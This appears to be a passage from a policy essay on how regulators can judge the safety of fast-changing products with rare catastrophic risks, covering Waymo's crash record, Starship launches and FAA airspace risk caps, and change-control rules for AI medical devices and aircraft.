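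Fixing faults as they appear helps less and less, because the faults that cause frequent failures show up first. In one command-and-control system that Littlewood and Strigini examined, total testing time grew nearly twelvefold between the 40th failure and the 130th, while the expected time to the next failure grew less than fourfold. They also cite data on some large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running. A customer with one machine would almost certainly never encounter any given one of these faults, but a company running 5,000 machines all the time would encounter each one about once a year.

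They apply the same reasoning to a firm's past products. If a firm has used one method on *n* products and all of them met the standard, an observer with no other information should estimate a (*n* + 1)/(*n* + 2) chance that the next one will too. After fifty successes, that chance is 51/52, which leaves about a 2% chance that the next product will fall short. That risk is very low by most commercial standards but much too high if the shortfall could kill a few hundred people.

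Kalra and Paddock's *Driving to Safety* (2016) calculated how far driverless cars would have to travel to demonstrate their safety. Americans had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles of driving in 2013. By the rule of three, a company would need 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that its cars do no worse than human drivers. That would take 100 cars 12.5 years, driving day and night at 25 miles per hour. If its cars really were 20% safer than human drivers, the company would need about 11 billion miles, or 500 years with the same fleet, to have a good chance of showing it. Reported injuries are about 70 times as common as deaths, so showing that the cars do no worse on injuries would take only 3.9 million miles without one, or about two months.

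Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers can't "drive their way to safety" and also need other methods, such as simulation and pilot studies. RAND's *With Driverless Cars, How Safe Is Safe Enough?* (2016) notes that putting the cars on the road early might bring them to the safety of an average driver sooner and save more lives overall, but that one bad crash could turn the public against the whole industry.

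### Near misses, components and prior knowledge

Supporters of lighter review can reply that nobody judges an operator by its clean record alone. Strigini accepts this, and Jones (2025), in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, quotes him saying that the RAND conclusion is right "if you use as your only evidence of safety" the distance driven without an accident. Engineers usually have other evidence as well.

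The rule of three can also mislead a regulator who treats its upper limit as an estimate. Suppose officials must choose between an old rocket that fails on 2% of flights and a new one with 100 clean flights. The new rocket is probably the better choice, because the formula that Littlewood and Strigini use for past products puts the chance that its next flight fails at about 1%. But the rule of three gives it a limit of 3%, so a cautious official might choose the old one. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* argues more generally that it is "better to be candid than conservative", which means putting everything one knows into the starting belief and keeping the full range of uncertainty in the calculation.

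Tests of components can supply some of that knowledge. Debris from a launch usually threatens a town only if the rocket strays and the system for destroying it also fails. Engineers need about 300 clean trials of each, 600 in all, to show that each failure happens less than once in 100 times. If the two failures are independent, the chance of both is below one in 10,000, which would take 30,000 clean flights to show from flights alone.

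Littlewood and Strigini describe experiments in which separate teams wrote versions of the same program. Using several versions improved reliability, but by much less than if the versions had failed independently, partly because an input that makes one team's program fail tends to be difficult for the others too. A draft guide for British nuclear inspectors at the time assumed that safety-critical software, however well built, would fail at least once in 10,000 demands, so a plant that needed more protection had to get it from a separate safeguard.

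Near misses help in estimating the risk of a rare disaster because they happen more often than the disaster does. Suppose, with invented figures, that an industry has one collision for every 200 near misses, and that an operator has had 50 near misses and no collisions in 10,000 trips. The lack of collisions alone cannot rule out a collision rate of one in 3,300 trips. Applying the industry ratio to the near misses gives a rate of about one in 40,000. This estimate is much better, but it holds only if the operator reports its near misses honestly and its near misses lead to collisions as often as other firms' do.

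Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, revisited their argument and found its basic message still valid. Faster computers had made very long simulated tests possible, but it was then uncertain whether the simulation was realistic and whether the program that checked the results was right. They also corrected readers who thought they had claimed a fixed limit on what anyone can demonstrate, explaining that the limit depends on the system, the evidence engineers can collect about it and how much they know about similar systems.

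### Waymo's record

Waymo, the driverless taxi company owned by Google's parent, Alphabet, has now driven enough miles to test these arguments. By the end of June 2026, its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver. Waymo compares their crashes with those expected of average human drivers over the same distance in the same parts of the same cities, and counts every crash regardless of fault. The crash counts below are calculated from its published percentages.

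| Crashes involving | Waymo | Average human drivers | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | About 180 | About 1,020 | 82% |
| An airbag going off | About 80 | About 440 | 82% |
| A serious injury or death | About 3 | About 58 | 95% |

Waymo did this analysis itself, but it used crash reports that federal rules require, published the data and followed methods from peer-reviewed papers. The comparison group includes drunk and distracted drivers and people in older cars, so the analysis does not show that Waymo drives better than a sober, attentive person in a new car. The human figures also exclude freeways, and none of the cities has much snow. These limits could hardly explain such a large gap in injuries. Even in the smallest group, with three serious crashes, the true average could plausibly be as high as nine, which is still far below 58.

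Deaths are harder to judge because Waymo counts them together with serious injuries. A record of 271.3 million miles with no deaths would put the company's rate below 1.1 deaths per 100 million miles, almost exactly the figure Kalra and Paddock used for human drivers. Waymo was already driving more than 4 million miles a week by then, so it would have passed 275 million in early July. But at least one person had died. In January 2025, a speeding car in San Francisco hit stopped traffic that included an empty Waymo, killing someone in another vehicle. The table shows how much each death changes the limit.

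| Deaths in 271.3 million miles | Rate per 100 million miles | Highest rate the record can't rule out |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1.1 |
| 1 | 0.4 | 1.7 |
| 2 | 0.7 | 2.3 |
| 3 | 1.1 | 2.9 |

It is debatable whether to count deaths that Waymo did not cause. In August 2026, a man died in Dallas after a car hit him and threw him into a Waymo in the opposite lane, according to CBS News' *Man dies after being hit by car* (2026). The human figure of 1.09 includes deaths that were not the surviving driver's fault, so leaving out such deaths only for Waymo would bias the comparison in its favor. But counting them in full would bias it against Waymo. When two human drivers collide and one person dies, the national figure spreads that death over the miles of both cars, while a death in a crash between a Waymo and another car is divided by Waymo's miles alone.

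Waymo's cars probably kill fewer people per mile than human drivers do, since most fatal crashes are more severe versions of the crashes that Waymo has cut by four fifths or more. The record can't yet show how many fewer. Waymo built that record by carrying the public for years, so officials did not have it when they first had to decide whether to let the cars drive themselves.

Crash rates also miss dangerous behaviour that has not yet hurt anyone. In December 2025 Waymo recalled its software because its cars had driven past stopped school buses that had their red lights flashing. On 6 November 2026 the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road-safety regulator, began to examine whether the repair had worked. The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened a recall query* reports that most of the incidents the agency knew of had happened after the date on which Waymo said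 the new software was fully in place.

The same thing happened on freeways. In June 2026, Waymo recalled more than 3,800 cars because the software could take them into construction zones at speed (Dent, 2026, *Waymo recalls over 3,800 robotaxis that might drive onto closed freeways*). In November, California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo from the state's freeways after three of its cars entered a closed section of Highway 101 and another tried to pass police who were slowing traffic. The department complained of "recurring incursions" (Paoletto, 2026, *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*). Waymo then recalled all 4,488 of its vehicles for two faults, one involving closed freeway lanes and the other police hand signals (Rivers, 2026, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*).

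Waymo said the freeway incidents caused no collisions or injuries, so they don't raise its crash rate. A driver can pass stopped school buses for years without hitting a child, and an official who looked only at crashes would have seen an 82% reduction in injuries and no reason to act. California acted on near misses, as supporters of lighter review say regulators should be able to do. But it was giving extra scrutiny to an operator with an excellent injury record, and a rule that reduced review because of that record would have made the fault easier to miss.

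### Good scores before a disaster

The Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio began 2002 with all green results in the Reactor Oversight Process. In March, workers repairing a cracked nozzle on top of the reactor found that cooling water had been leaking through the crack. Boric acid in the water had eaten a roughly football-sized hole through more than six inches of steel, leaving only a stainless steel lining less than half an inch thick that was not designed to hold in the reactor's pressure.

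The performance indicators counted things like unplanned shutdowns, and a slowly thinning lid doesn't cause any. But there had been signs of the damage. Staff had found dried acid on the lid during earlier refuelling stops and had not cleaned all of it off, and rust was clogging filters in the reactor building so fast that workers had to change them every couple of days. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission later graded the problem red, and the plant stayed shut for two years.

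BP's refinery in Texas City also had safety scores that did not reflect its dangers. On 23 March 2005, operators restarting a unit overfilled a tower with flammable liquid, which overflowed through an old vent stack into the open air. The vapour exploded, killing 15 people and injuring about 180. Those killed were contractors who had no part in the restart and were in and around temporary trailers that BP had put too close to the unit.

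The US Chemical Safety Board found that the refinery's rate of recordable injuries in 2004 was the lowest in its history. BP had treated that rate as a sign that the site was safe. But most recordable injuries come from falls, cuts and strains, and a company can reduce them with better gloves and handrails while its pressure vessels and alarms decay. The board also found that the same vent stack had released flammable vapour in eight serious incidents between 1994 and 2004. Two of them led to fires, but the refinery kept using the stack.

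Frequent harms are a good guide to rare ones only when both have the same causes. This is roughly the case for Waymo, because a collision that breaks an arm at 20 miles per hour can kill at 50. At Texas City the causes were different, so no number of injury-free shifts would have shown whether the tower's level gauge worked. The larger the disaster a regulator worries about, the less likely it is to share causes with everyday accidents. For operator B, scuffed landing legs or late payloads would show little about whether the destruct system works.

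### Learning from success and from failure

A record may also matter for what it has taught the operator. *Failing to Learn?* (2010), by the management researchers Peter Madsen and Vinit Desai, used the history of orbital launches by governments and companies around the world to compare how much each organisation's past successes and failures improved its later results. Organisations learned more from failures than from successes, and those lessons faded more slowly. How much they learned depended on the size of the failure and on how much experience they already had.

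NASA's experience with the Shuttle fits this finding. In October 2002, foam came off Atlantis's fuel tank during launch and hit one of the boosters. The mission succeeded, and NASA kept flying while it investigated. Three months later, foam struck Columbia's wing and made the hole that destroyed the shuttle during re-entry, killing all seven people aboard. The investigators made 29 recommendations, and NASA did not fly again for two and a half years. Both events began with the same fault, but NASA made large changes only after the fatal one.

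The study is limited as evidence about safety because it measured whether launches succeeded, not whether they endangered anyone on the ground. Organisations that frequently fail also have more obvious faults to fix, so some of their improvement might have come without any special lesson from failure. Still, the result somewhat supports SpaceX's method, since a company that flies early versions and examines what broke should learn faster than one that waits until it expects to succeed.

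If lessons from success fade faster than lessons from failure, a long run of successes is a weaker reason to relax review. An operator with 200 successful flights since its last explosion may be less alert than it was just after that explosion, although its record looks better every month. A regulator could ask such an operator to report its anomalies, the flights that succeeded although something went wrong, and check what it changed after each one. The operator could also learn from these failures before anyone is hurt. But this would work only if operators could report anomalies without losing their good standing. Otherwise, the firms with the cleanest records would include some that had stopped reporting.

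## Rocket launches: a limit on each flight or on the yearly total

An American launch company must meet the same risk limits on each flight whether it launches twice a year or 165 times. Until June 2026 the FAA also capped the total yearly risk, but only for people in aircraft. A few months after removing that cap, it began to study a SpaceX proposal to launch Starship from Texas up to 456 times a year, 18 times the current limit.

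### What each launch may risk

The limit of 0.0001 expected casualties protects members of the public who are not in aircraft. To protect those who are, the FAA works out before a launch where dangerous debris would have more than a one-in-a-million chance of hitting an aircraft, and closes that area to uninvolved aircraft. FAA's *Debris Response Areas* describes a second, larger zone that controllers can clear once a rocket has failed. They tell aircraft passing through to leave, turn others away and hold departures at nearby airports until the debris has come down. The agency generally does not apply these procedures outside American airspace, though Starship's usual route to the Atlantic crosses the Caribbean, where other countries control much of the airspace.

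The yearly total that this limit allows depends on the number of launches. Jspace News' *FAA extends Starbase comments on SpaceX Starship plan* (2026) reports that SpaceX may launch 25 Starships a year from Starbase, its site in Texas, and wants to move to 100 and then 456. Daleo's *FAA Examining 11 Rules to Streamline Commercial Space Activity* (2026) reports 217 licensed operations nationwide in 2025 and a federal goal of 10,000 a year by 2035. The table assumes that each flight uses its whole allowance.

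| Operations a year | Expected casualties a year | Average time between casualties |
|---|---|---|
| 25 (Starbase now) | 0.0025 | 400 years |
| 100 (Starbase, first phase) | 0.01 | 100 years |
| 217 (whole country, 2025) | 0.022 | 46 years |
| 456 (Starbase, second phase) | 0.046 | 22 years |
| 10,000 (federal goal for 2035) | 1 | 1 year |

The true totals should be lower, because the risk from a well-tried rocket launching over open sea is probably far below the limit. But the Starbase rows count only launches. A return from orbit has its own limit of 0.0001, so if all 456 Starships came back, the last Starbase figure could double to 0.091.

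A rocket with a better safety record could pose about the same risk per launch as before and launch many more times. Once it proves reliable, its estimated risk on the old route falls, and its owner can apply for a route over more people. If the chance of failure falls by nine tenths, ten times as many people can live under the path without breaking the limit. By late 2025, SpaceX was asking to fly Starship over parts of Florida and Mexico, according to ProPublica.

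### Why 6,412 aircraft

The FAA's air traffic control arm normally requires that any one hazard have less than a one-in-a-billion chance of causing a fatal accident on a flight. Aircraft flying near a launch often could not meet that standard, and the FAA estimated in *Application of the Acceptable Level of Risk (ALR) to Space Missions* (2023) that the measures needed to meet it would take years to put in place. Its ALR policy let those aircraft face a risk of up to one in ten million, 100 times the normal limit, but restricted how many could do so.

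The FAA's *Application of the Acceptable Level of Risk to Space Missions* (2024) describes how analysts draw lines around a rocket's path that join places of equal risk, like contour lines on a map. For an ordinary orbital launch, the rules depended on which of these lines an aircraft crossed.

| Risk on the map | Could aircraft fly there during a launch? |
|---|---|
| Above 1 in a million | No |
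| 1 in a million to 1 in 10 million | Yes, if they crossed the rocket's path at 30 degrees or more, if they passed through about as quickly as that, or if controllers had a plan for clearing the area |
| 1 in 10 million to 1 in 100 million | Yes, without conditions |

Every flight that came inside the one-in-100-million line counted towards a cap of 6,412 in any 12 months.

The FAA worked back to this number from a goal. It wanted to be 95% confident that falling debris would cause no fatal accident in 80 years, an average lifetime. If accidents happen at random, at an average rate of *r* a year, the chance of none in 80 years is e^(−80*r*). Setting this equal to 0.95 gives

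*r* = 0.0513 ÷ 80 ≈ 0.00064

which is one accident every 1,560 years. If each exposed flight runs the maximum risk of one in ten million, it takes 6,412 of them a year to reach that rate.

Most of them ran less than the maximum risk. According to the 2024 policy, a flight's actual risk averages about a tenth of the figure on the map, because the map assumes an aircraft circling in one place, while a real one passes through. The next table shows the chance of at least one fatal accident in 80 years at the maximum risk and at a tenth of it.

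| Exposed flights a year | Each at 1 in 10 million | Each at 1 in 100 million |
|---|---|---|
| 6,412 (the cap) | 5% | 0.5% |
| 64,120 | 40% | 5% |
| 120,000 | 62% | 9% |

The last row is a guess at what 10,000 operations a year would bring. Between October 2020 and September 2021, the average launch exposed 12 flights, so the FAA estimated that the cap would allow about 534 launches a year. At 12 flights each, the 217 operations of 2025 would have used about two fifths of the cap. That average may well be out of date, because airlines were flying less during the pandemic and Starship flies through busier airspace than a rocket that heads straight out over the Atlantic. Even at 12 flights each, 456 Starships and another year of 165 Falcon 9s would expose about 7,450 flights, which is over the cap.

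The maximum risk of one in ten million isn't negligible beside the ordinary risk of flying. The International Air Transport Association counted seven fatal accidents in 40.6 million airline flights in 2024, or about one in six million. Exposure to the maximum would raise an aircraft's risk for that flight by more than half, and exposure to a tenth of the maximum would raise it by about 6%.

The cap also counted aircraft, regardless of how many people were on board. Aaron Boley, who studies the danger at the University of British Columbia, told ProPublica that 300 grams of debris could destroy an airliner. Suppose a launch exposes 12 airliners, each carrying 150 people, to the maximum risk of 0.0000001. The expected number of deaths is 12 × 150 × 0.0000001, or 0.00018, nearly twice the limit for everybody on the ground. At a tenth of the risk, it would be 0.000018. On either figure, people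 in aircraft could account for a substantial part of a launch's danger, but the limit of 0.0001 leaves them out.

### The memo of June 2026

Head reported in *FAA will accept more risk to aircraft from space debris* (October 2026) that the FAA's Executive Safety Council had removed the 12-month cap in a memo dated 8 June, four days before SpaceX listed its shares on the Nasdaq. Aircraft still may not enter the most dangerous airspace around a launch.

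Until then, the FAA had treated the cap as a condition of accepting more risk to each aircraft. Its 2023 notice paired a higher risk for individual aircraft with a limit on how many were exposed to it. In 2024 the agency dropped the wording that had called the policy temporary, but it warned staff that the conditions "cannot be applied piecemeal" and that anyone who could not meet them all could not use the policy. Closures still limit how many aircraft each launch exposes to risk, but the yearly total can now grow with the number of launches.

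The old cap did have faults. It gave a flight with a risk of one in 100 million the same weight as a flight with a risk of one in ten million, so it could have halted launches when the real risk was a tenth of what the FAA was willing to accept. It also covered the whole country, so a small company might have found late in the year that SpaceX had used most of the allowance.

A better yearly limit could have fixed the first fault. The FAA's method already estimates the risk to aircraft near each launch, so the agency could add up those estimates and cap the sum at 0.00064 a year. A company that launched at a quieter hour, or on a route with fewer aircraft beneath it, would use less of the allowance. If the average flight had a risk of one in 100 million, the cap would allow about 64,000 flights a year, ten times the old cap, and still meet the same 95% goal.

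The memo came amid a wider federal effort to make launching easier. In August 2026 the FAA asked for comments on "priority airspace" for launches, though nobody had yet decided what priority would mean for other airspace users (Ryan, 2026, *FAA Seeks Input on ‘Priority Airspace’ for Space Launches*). In November, citing a 2025 executive order, the agency proposed changing how operators show that they have guarded against accidents with many casualties, which is the part of the launch rules that deals most directly with severity (Jspace News, 2026, *FAA proposes three changes to commercial launch safety rules*). A broader overhaul of licensing is planned for 2027 (Ryan, 2026, *FAA Announces New Commercial Space Rules*). By early December the FAA was considering 11 proposals, according to Daleo, including one that would exclude launch staff from the count of members of the public whom debris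 could reach.

### Three failures over busy airspace

Starship's 2025 flights tested how well the FAA could protect aircraft. In 2022 the agency had approved up to five launches a year from Texas and predicted that the effect on air traffic would be "minor or minimal". Three of the five launches in 2025 failed, and ProPublica reconstructed what happened to nearby aircraft.

| | Flight 7, 16 January | Flight 8, 6 March | Flight 9, 27 May |
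|---|---|---|---|
| What failed | Upper stage exploded on the way up | Upper stage exploded on the way up | Booster exploded over the Gulf, upper stage broke up over the Indian Ocean |
| Precautions for aircraft | Zones drawn beforehand, closed after the explosion | Pilots told of the possible zones 100 minutes before launch | Airspace closed beforehand for 1,600 nautical miles |
| Aircraft affected by the failure | At least 11 in the closed zone | At least 5 in the closed zones | 1 diverted, 1 held for 24 minutes |

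After Flight 7, fragments fell across an area nearly the size of New Jersey. The FAA reopened the sky after about 86 minutes, but Shana Diez, a SpaceX executive, told a conference a few weeks later that the debris had taken "hours" to come down. After Flight 8, the FAA reopened the sky in about 30 minutes because the US Space Force had reported that all the debris was down. The Space Force later acknowledged that it had relied on computer models rather than tracking the debris in real time. John Crassidis, an aerospace engineer at the University at Buffalo, called such predictions "an educated guess" at best.

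The same kind of modelling supports the figure of one in ten million, and experience can't confirm it. By the rule of three, a full year at the old cap without an accident would show only that the risk was below about one in 2,100 per exposed flight. If the models were wrong by a factor of ten, the FAA would probably not learn this from the accident record for decades. This is a reason for caution about the yearly total, because a tenfold error matters little over five launches but a good deal over 456.

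The FAA became more cautious. It chose an off-peak hour for Flight 9 and warned that the airspace closure could affect 175 flights or more. British officials, worried about their Caribbean territories, had asked for a different route or other precautions. The agency advised the main airport in Turks and Caicos to close during the launch. When the booster exploded, no debris fell outside the closed area.

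Closing more airspace in advance replaces a small risk of disaster with certain delays, and the delays also add up. At 175 flights per launch, 456 launches a year would disrupt about 80,000 flights. The number might be much smaller, because the FAA could close less airspace once Starship became more reliable, but somebody would have to decide how much reliability was enough. Pilots still have reason to worry. In January 2026 the agency told them to take extra care when flying beneath launch paths because of possible "catastrophic failures resulting in debris fields". The Air Current, an aviation news service, linked the warning to scrutiny of the FAA after The Wall Street Journal found internal agency documents that described a 2025 Starship explosion as a "potential extreme safety risk" to aircraft.

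### Launching again before the investigation ends

SpaceX launched Flights 8 and 9 while the investigation into the previous failure was still open. The FAA allowed this under expedited return to flight, a practice it began during the first Trump administration. The practice lets a company launch again before it has finished explaining an accident if its safety systems worked. Coleman, the former head of the FAA's commercial space office, told ProPublica that the agency had confirmed that Flight 7's safety systems worked, including the destruct system.

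The practice fits Gerstenmaier's distinction between risk to the test and risk to the public. If the systems that protect outsiders worked, waiting for a full explanation would delay the company without protecting anybody. The argument is good as applied to people on the ground, because the destruct system is meant to keep a stray rocket away from towns. It is weaker for people in aircraft, because a rocket that breaks up in the intended area still scatters debris through the sky below. The cause of the explosion matters a great deal to their safety, and Flight 8 exploded at much the same point in its climb as Flight 7.

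After the January explosion, the Air Line Pilots Association called for a halt to testing. Its safety chair, Steve Jangelis, wrote that crews had learned where the danger was only after the rocket blew up, when it was "much too late" to plan around it. The FAA promised to review its procedures, and the advance notice before Flight 8 addressed part of his complaint. In May, while the investigation into Flight 8 was still open, the agency cleared Flight 9, saying that SpaceX had "satisfactorily addressed" the causes.

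On 22 May 2026, SpaceX flew a redesigned Starship for the first time, on Flight 12, and the booster came down hard in the Gulf after several engines failed to restart. According to Spaceflight Now's *FAA requires SpaceX-led mishap investigation before resumption of Starship launches* (2026), the FAA required an investigation before the next flight, although nobody had been hurt and no public property had been damaged. SpaceX led the investigation, with the FAA overseeing it and approving the final report. The company had gone through the same process after each of the first four Starship flights and after Flights 7, 8 and 9, so eight of the first 12 flights led to an investigation.

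The agency closed the case on 13 July, after 52 days. BNN Bloomberg lists heat damage to the booster during separation and wrong settings in the engines' alarm system among the causes, and SpaceX identified four corrections. Flight 13's booster then also splashed down hard. According to Spaceflight Now's *Starship returns to Earth* (2026), trouble with three engines cut short the booster's return burn, and only eight of the 13 engines needed for landing fired. Completing the investigation did not guarantee a working booster, though both boosters were aiming for open water, where SpaceX lost a rocket in a crash but few other people were at risk.

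That comparison slightly favours SpaceX. In 2026, outsiders were safe mostly because of where the rocket came down, and a few more weeks of paperwork would have added little protection. The 2025 explosions in the Caribbean happened above other people's flight paths, so the missing explanation was a better reason to wait than in 2026.

### From 5 launches a year to 456

In May 2025, between the second and third failures, the FAA raised the limit at Starbase from 5 launches a year to 25. Under the proposal it began to study in October 2026, SpaceX could launch up to 100 times a year at any hour in a first phase. The second phase, several years later, would allow 456 launches and 912 landings a year, with launches on weekdays only. That averages nearly nine launches a week, and the FAA assumes that half would take place at night. The agency will compare the proposal with only one alternative,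 leaving the limit at 25.

The purpose of SpaceX's programme is to launch often. Before its stock-market listing, the company told investors that its growth depended on raising its "launch cadence and payload capacity", and Elon Musk has spoken of as many as 10,000 Starship launches a year by 2030. SpaceX has long complained about licensing delays, and it says that the lessons from each failure make the rocket more reliable.

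The flights in the autumn of 2026 support it. Flight 14, on 28 September, was the first to take Starship to orbit. SpaceX first put the ship on a path that would have ended in a safe splashdown even if controllers had lost contact with it. Because one engine had shut down early, SpaceX sent the ship on to orbit only after checking it. Once the ship had released its satellites, SpaceX brought it down after three hours instead of the planned six orbits. On Flight 15 in November, the company planned to return the ship to Texas only if the systems needed for re-entry and landing were healthy, according to *Starship Flight 15* (David, 2026). The tower caught the ship, but SpaceX called off the booster's catch for safety reasons.

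These were careful decisions, since SpaceX could have taken more risk for a better show. They are also better evidence for a regulator than the number of successes, because they show what SpaceX does when something looks wrong. But a regulator can learn little from two good flights about the chance of a rare accident. The 2025 tests also ended with two good flights, and then SpaceX changed the design and Flight 12 lost its booster.

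The pilots' union has asked for restrictions on Starship rather than an end to it. In an October 2025 letter, it told the FAA that testing over densely populated areas "should not be allowed" until the rocket was more reliable, and warned that airspace closures for the proposed Florida routes could cripple air traffic in the centre of the state. A year later it urged the agency to develop "robust airspace management tools" for Starship launches, according to Targeted News Service. Diez had made a similar request about SpaceX in early 2025, saying she wanted the FAA to know in real time where a rocket was and where its debris could fall. Better tracking would let controllers close less airspace for less time, which should help both airlines and SpaceX, but it would not settle how many launches a year are acceptable.

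Coleman, who said the 2025 accidents had stayed within the FAA's limits, also told ProPublica that the agency needed to take "a real hard look" at its tools as launches increased. The two statements are consistent because the yearly total can keep growing even if every launch stays within its limit.

### Rules that tighten with volume

The yearly caps on Starship launches come from environmental review. If SpaceX wants to launch more often than the last review assumed, the FAA already has to study the effects again, including noise, wildlife, air quality and access to the coast. The FAA chose caps of 5 and 25 launches a year because SpaceX had proposed those numbers and the agency had studied them. It did not calculate either from a yearly limit on casualties.

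The FAA went further for drones in August 2025, when it proposed tying safety checks to fleet size for companies that fly drones beyond their operators' sight. A delivery company with up to 100 active drones could work under a permit, which the FAA would grant after a fairly quick check. A company with a larger fleet would need an operating certificate, however good its safety record. It would face closer FAA oversight and need a safety management system, a formal programme for finding and fixing hazards.

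The threshold mainly changes how operators are checked. The proposal would not cap the total risk that a company's drones add over a neighbourhood in a year, the gap that Jiang and colleagues found in the 2020 drone rules. Still, the threshold makes sense for sharing out scarce inspectors, because a fault in a large fleet's software or training affects more people before anybody notices it. The drawback is that a careful operator with 150 drones pays for more oversight than a careless one with 90.

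American military test ranges come closer to having a true cumulative limit. Their common safety standards, agreed through the Range Commanders Council, cap expected casualties at 0.0001 per mission, the same as the FAA's cap per launch. The standards also set a yearly figure of 0.003 for the general public, which thirty missions at the cap would reach. This figure is meant more as a check on a range's whole programme than as a condition for approving any one mission.

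The standard does not apply to Starbase, which is a private site, but the comparison is useful. Twenty-five launches at the FAA's per-launch ceiling would total 0.0025, just within the standard. At 456 launches, the total would be 15 times the limit, and SpaceX would have to bring its average down to 0.0000066 per launch, a fifteenth of what the FAA allows. It may be able to do that with a mature rocket launching over the Gulf, but it would be harder if SpaceX also wanted to use its better record to fly over Florida.

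Nuclear plants have a yearly limit that works well. A plant's operator must keep the dose to any member of the public below 1 millisievert a year, however often the plant releases small amounts of radioactive material. Unlike radiation, which instruments can measure, the risk of a launch accident has to be estimated with models. A yearly limit on launch risk would use the same models as the limit on each launch, so an error in them would affect every flight in the total.

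A limit for each site would also be easy to get around. The FAA has been reviewing Starship launches at two Florida sites as well as in Texas, and a company that had used up its allowance at one site could move flights to another. Passengers over the Caribbean might still be exposed to launches from all three. The old cap on aircraft avoided this problem by covering the whole country, but it made rivals share one allowance. The FAA could instead divide the total among companies, or let them buy and sell shares of it. A company with a safer rocket could then fly more often on the same share.

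A yearly limit of this kind doesn't have to stop a company from growing. To go from 25 launches a year to 100, SpaceX would have to show that each launch was four times safer than the limit requires at 25, and safer still to reach 456. SpaceX says that flying more often makes Starship safer. A yearly limit would require it to demonstrate that improvement before each increase, rather than afterward as the present rules allow.

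## How to review a product that keeps changing

Regulators usually approve one version of a product, but a firm that iterates rapidly soon sells or flies another. SpaceX, for example, would need evidence about the Starship it was about to fly before each increase in launches, and by the time it had that evidence it would probably be building a new version. If the regulator reviews every version in full, the firm spends much of its time waiting, but if it reviews only the first, the approval becomes less and less accurate about the version that could hurt people.

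When a product keeps changing, regulators can agree in advance on the changes a firm may make, re-examine only the parts that changed, approve one design and let the firm copy it, or audit the firm itself.

### Agreeing on changes in advance

Makers of medical software that uses AI often want to retrain it on new data after it goes on sale. Normally they must make a new submission to the FDA before any change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness. A 2022 law lets them instead submit a predetermined change control plan along with the device. Once the FDA has authorised the plan, they can make the changes it describes without a new submission. The law covers every kind of device, but the FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) focuses on those that use AI.

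The FDA's *Final Guidance* (2025), a webinar for manufacturers, describes the three parts of a plan. One part lists each planned change and the performance the changed device must reach. Another sets out how the maker will develop, test and introduce each change. The last assesses the risks of the changes, singly and together, and explains how the tests will control those risks. Before releasing an update, the maker checks that it followed the plan's methods, that the plan lists the change and that the device met the plan's targets. If all three are true, the maker keeps a record and releases the update. Otherwise, the ordinary rules apply, which usually require a new submission.

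The FDA has illustrated the idea with software that monitors intensive care patients and sounds an alarm when their condition becomes unstable. The maker might plan to retrain the software to raise fewer false alarms without missing more unstable patients. If the retrained version meets the plan's targets, the maker can release it without a new review. If the maker then finds that the software can predict instability 15 minutes ahead and wants to tell hospitals so, it does need a new review. The plan covered only a better alarm, and doctors would use a forecast differently.

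The rules also limit how much a device can change from what the FDA examined. When a maker seeks clearance for a new device by comparing it with one that has a plan, the comparison must use the version that existed before any planned changes. A significant change outside the plan requires a new submission, and the maker must establish the plan again for the changed device.

The method suits improvements that a firm can describe beforehand. It does little for a firm that learns what to change by watching things fail, as SpaceX does. It also relies on the maker to run its own tests honestly, and it protects patients only from harms that those tests measure.

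Recalls of AI-enabled medical devices suggest that the original review is often thin. *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Lee, Kramer and colleagues, 2025) matched 950 such devices to recall records and found 182 recalls involving 60 of them. About 43% of the recalls came within a year of clearance, roughly double the rate for all devices cleared by the same route. About 3.4% of devices had their first recall in the first year, compared with about 1.5% a year over the next two. Devices whose makers reported no clinical testing had 2.8 times the odds of a recall.

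A newer study, *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Medical Devices* (Ren, Fraser and Caiani, 2026), provides less certain evidence about the missing tests. It followed 903 devices, of which makers had recalled 43 after a median of about 15 months. Devices with missing information about clinical studies had a 39% higher rate of recall, but the plausible range ran from 16% lower to three and a half times higher.

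Neither study separated devices with change plans from the rest, so we can't tell from them whether the plans make devices safer. Lee and colleagues sorted the recalls by the cause the manufacturer gave, and faults such as wrong readings and lost functions account for 180 of the 182. That leaves at most two for changes made after the device went on sale, though a bad update that produced wrong readings might be counted among the 180. A plan to keep every later version as good as the first gives little assurance if hardly anyone tested the first. Lee and colleagues suggest, among other remedies, a clearance that lapses unless the maker supplies confirming data. This would suit products that change quickly, because someone would have to look at the current version before the clearance could continue.

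### Re-examining the parts that changed

By 2000 the FAA was seeing fewer completely new aircraft designs and more approved designs with many changes. It responded with *Type Certification Procedures for Changed Products*, known as the changed product rule. The rule governs changes to a type certificate, which is the FAA's approval of a design. The size of the change determines what the maker has to prove.

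| Change | How the FAA recognises it | What the maker must show |
|---|---|---|
| Substantial | So extensive that nearly the whole aircraft needs checking again, such as a move from a high wing to a low one | The whole aircraft meets today's standards, under a new certificate |
| Significant | Alters the general configuration or type of construction, or undermines the assumptions behind the approval, such as a cut in the number of flight crew | The change and the areas it affects meet today's standards, unless that is impractical or would add little safety |
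| Not significant | Anything smaller | The change and the areas it affects may meet older standards |

The original wording required a maker to show that the changed product as a whole complied. The FAA's *Type Certification Procedures for Changed Products* (2012) narrowed this to the change and the areas it affects. The principle is sensible, since new cabin seats don't make an unaltered wing less safe. But a change can affect parts that nobody touched, as a new flight-control program did on the 737 MAX, and the maker has to notice the effect before anyone can check it.

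Small changes can also add up to a very different aircraft without triggering a full review, because the maker compares each new version with an existing one. The FAA's *Changed Product Rule Aviation Rulemaking Committee Final Report* (2024) mentions the Piper J-3 Cub, a light aircraft whose thrust grew by 188% on a single certificate. Three successive increases of about 42% would produce that growth, and a rule that required a new certificate for any increase above 50% would not catch them.

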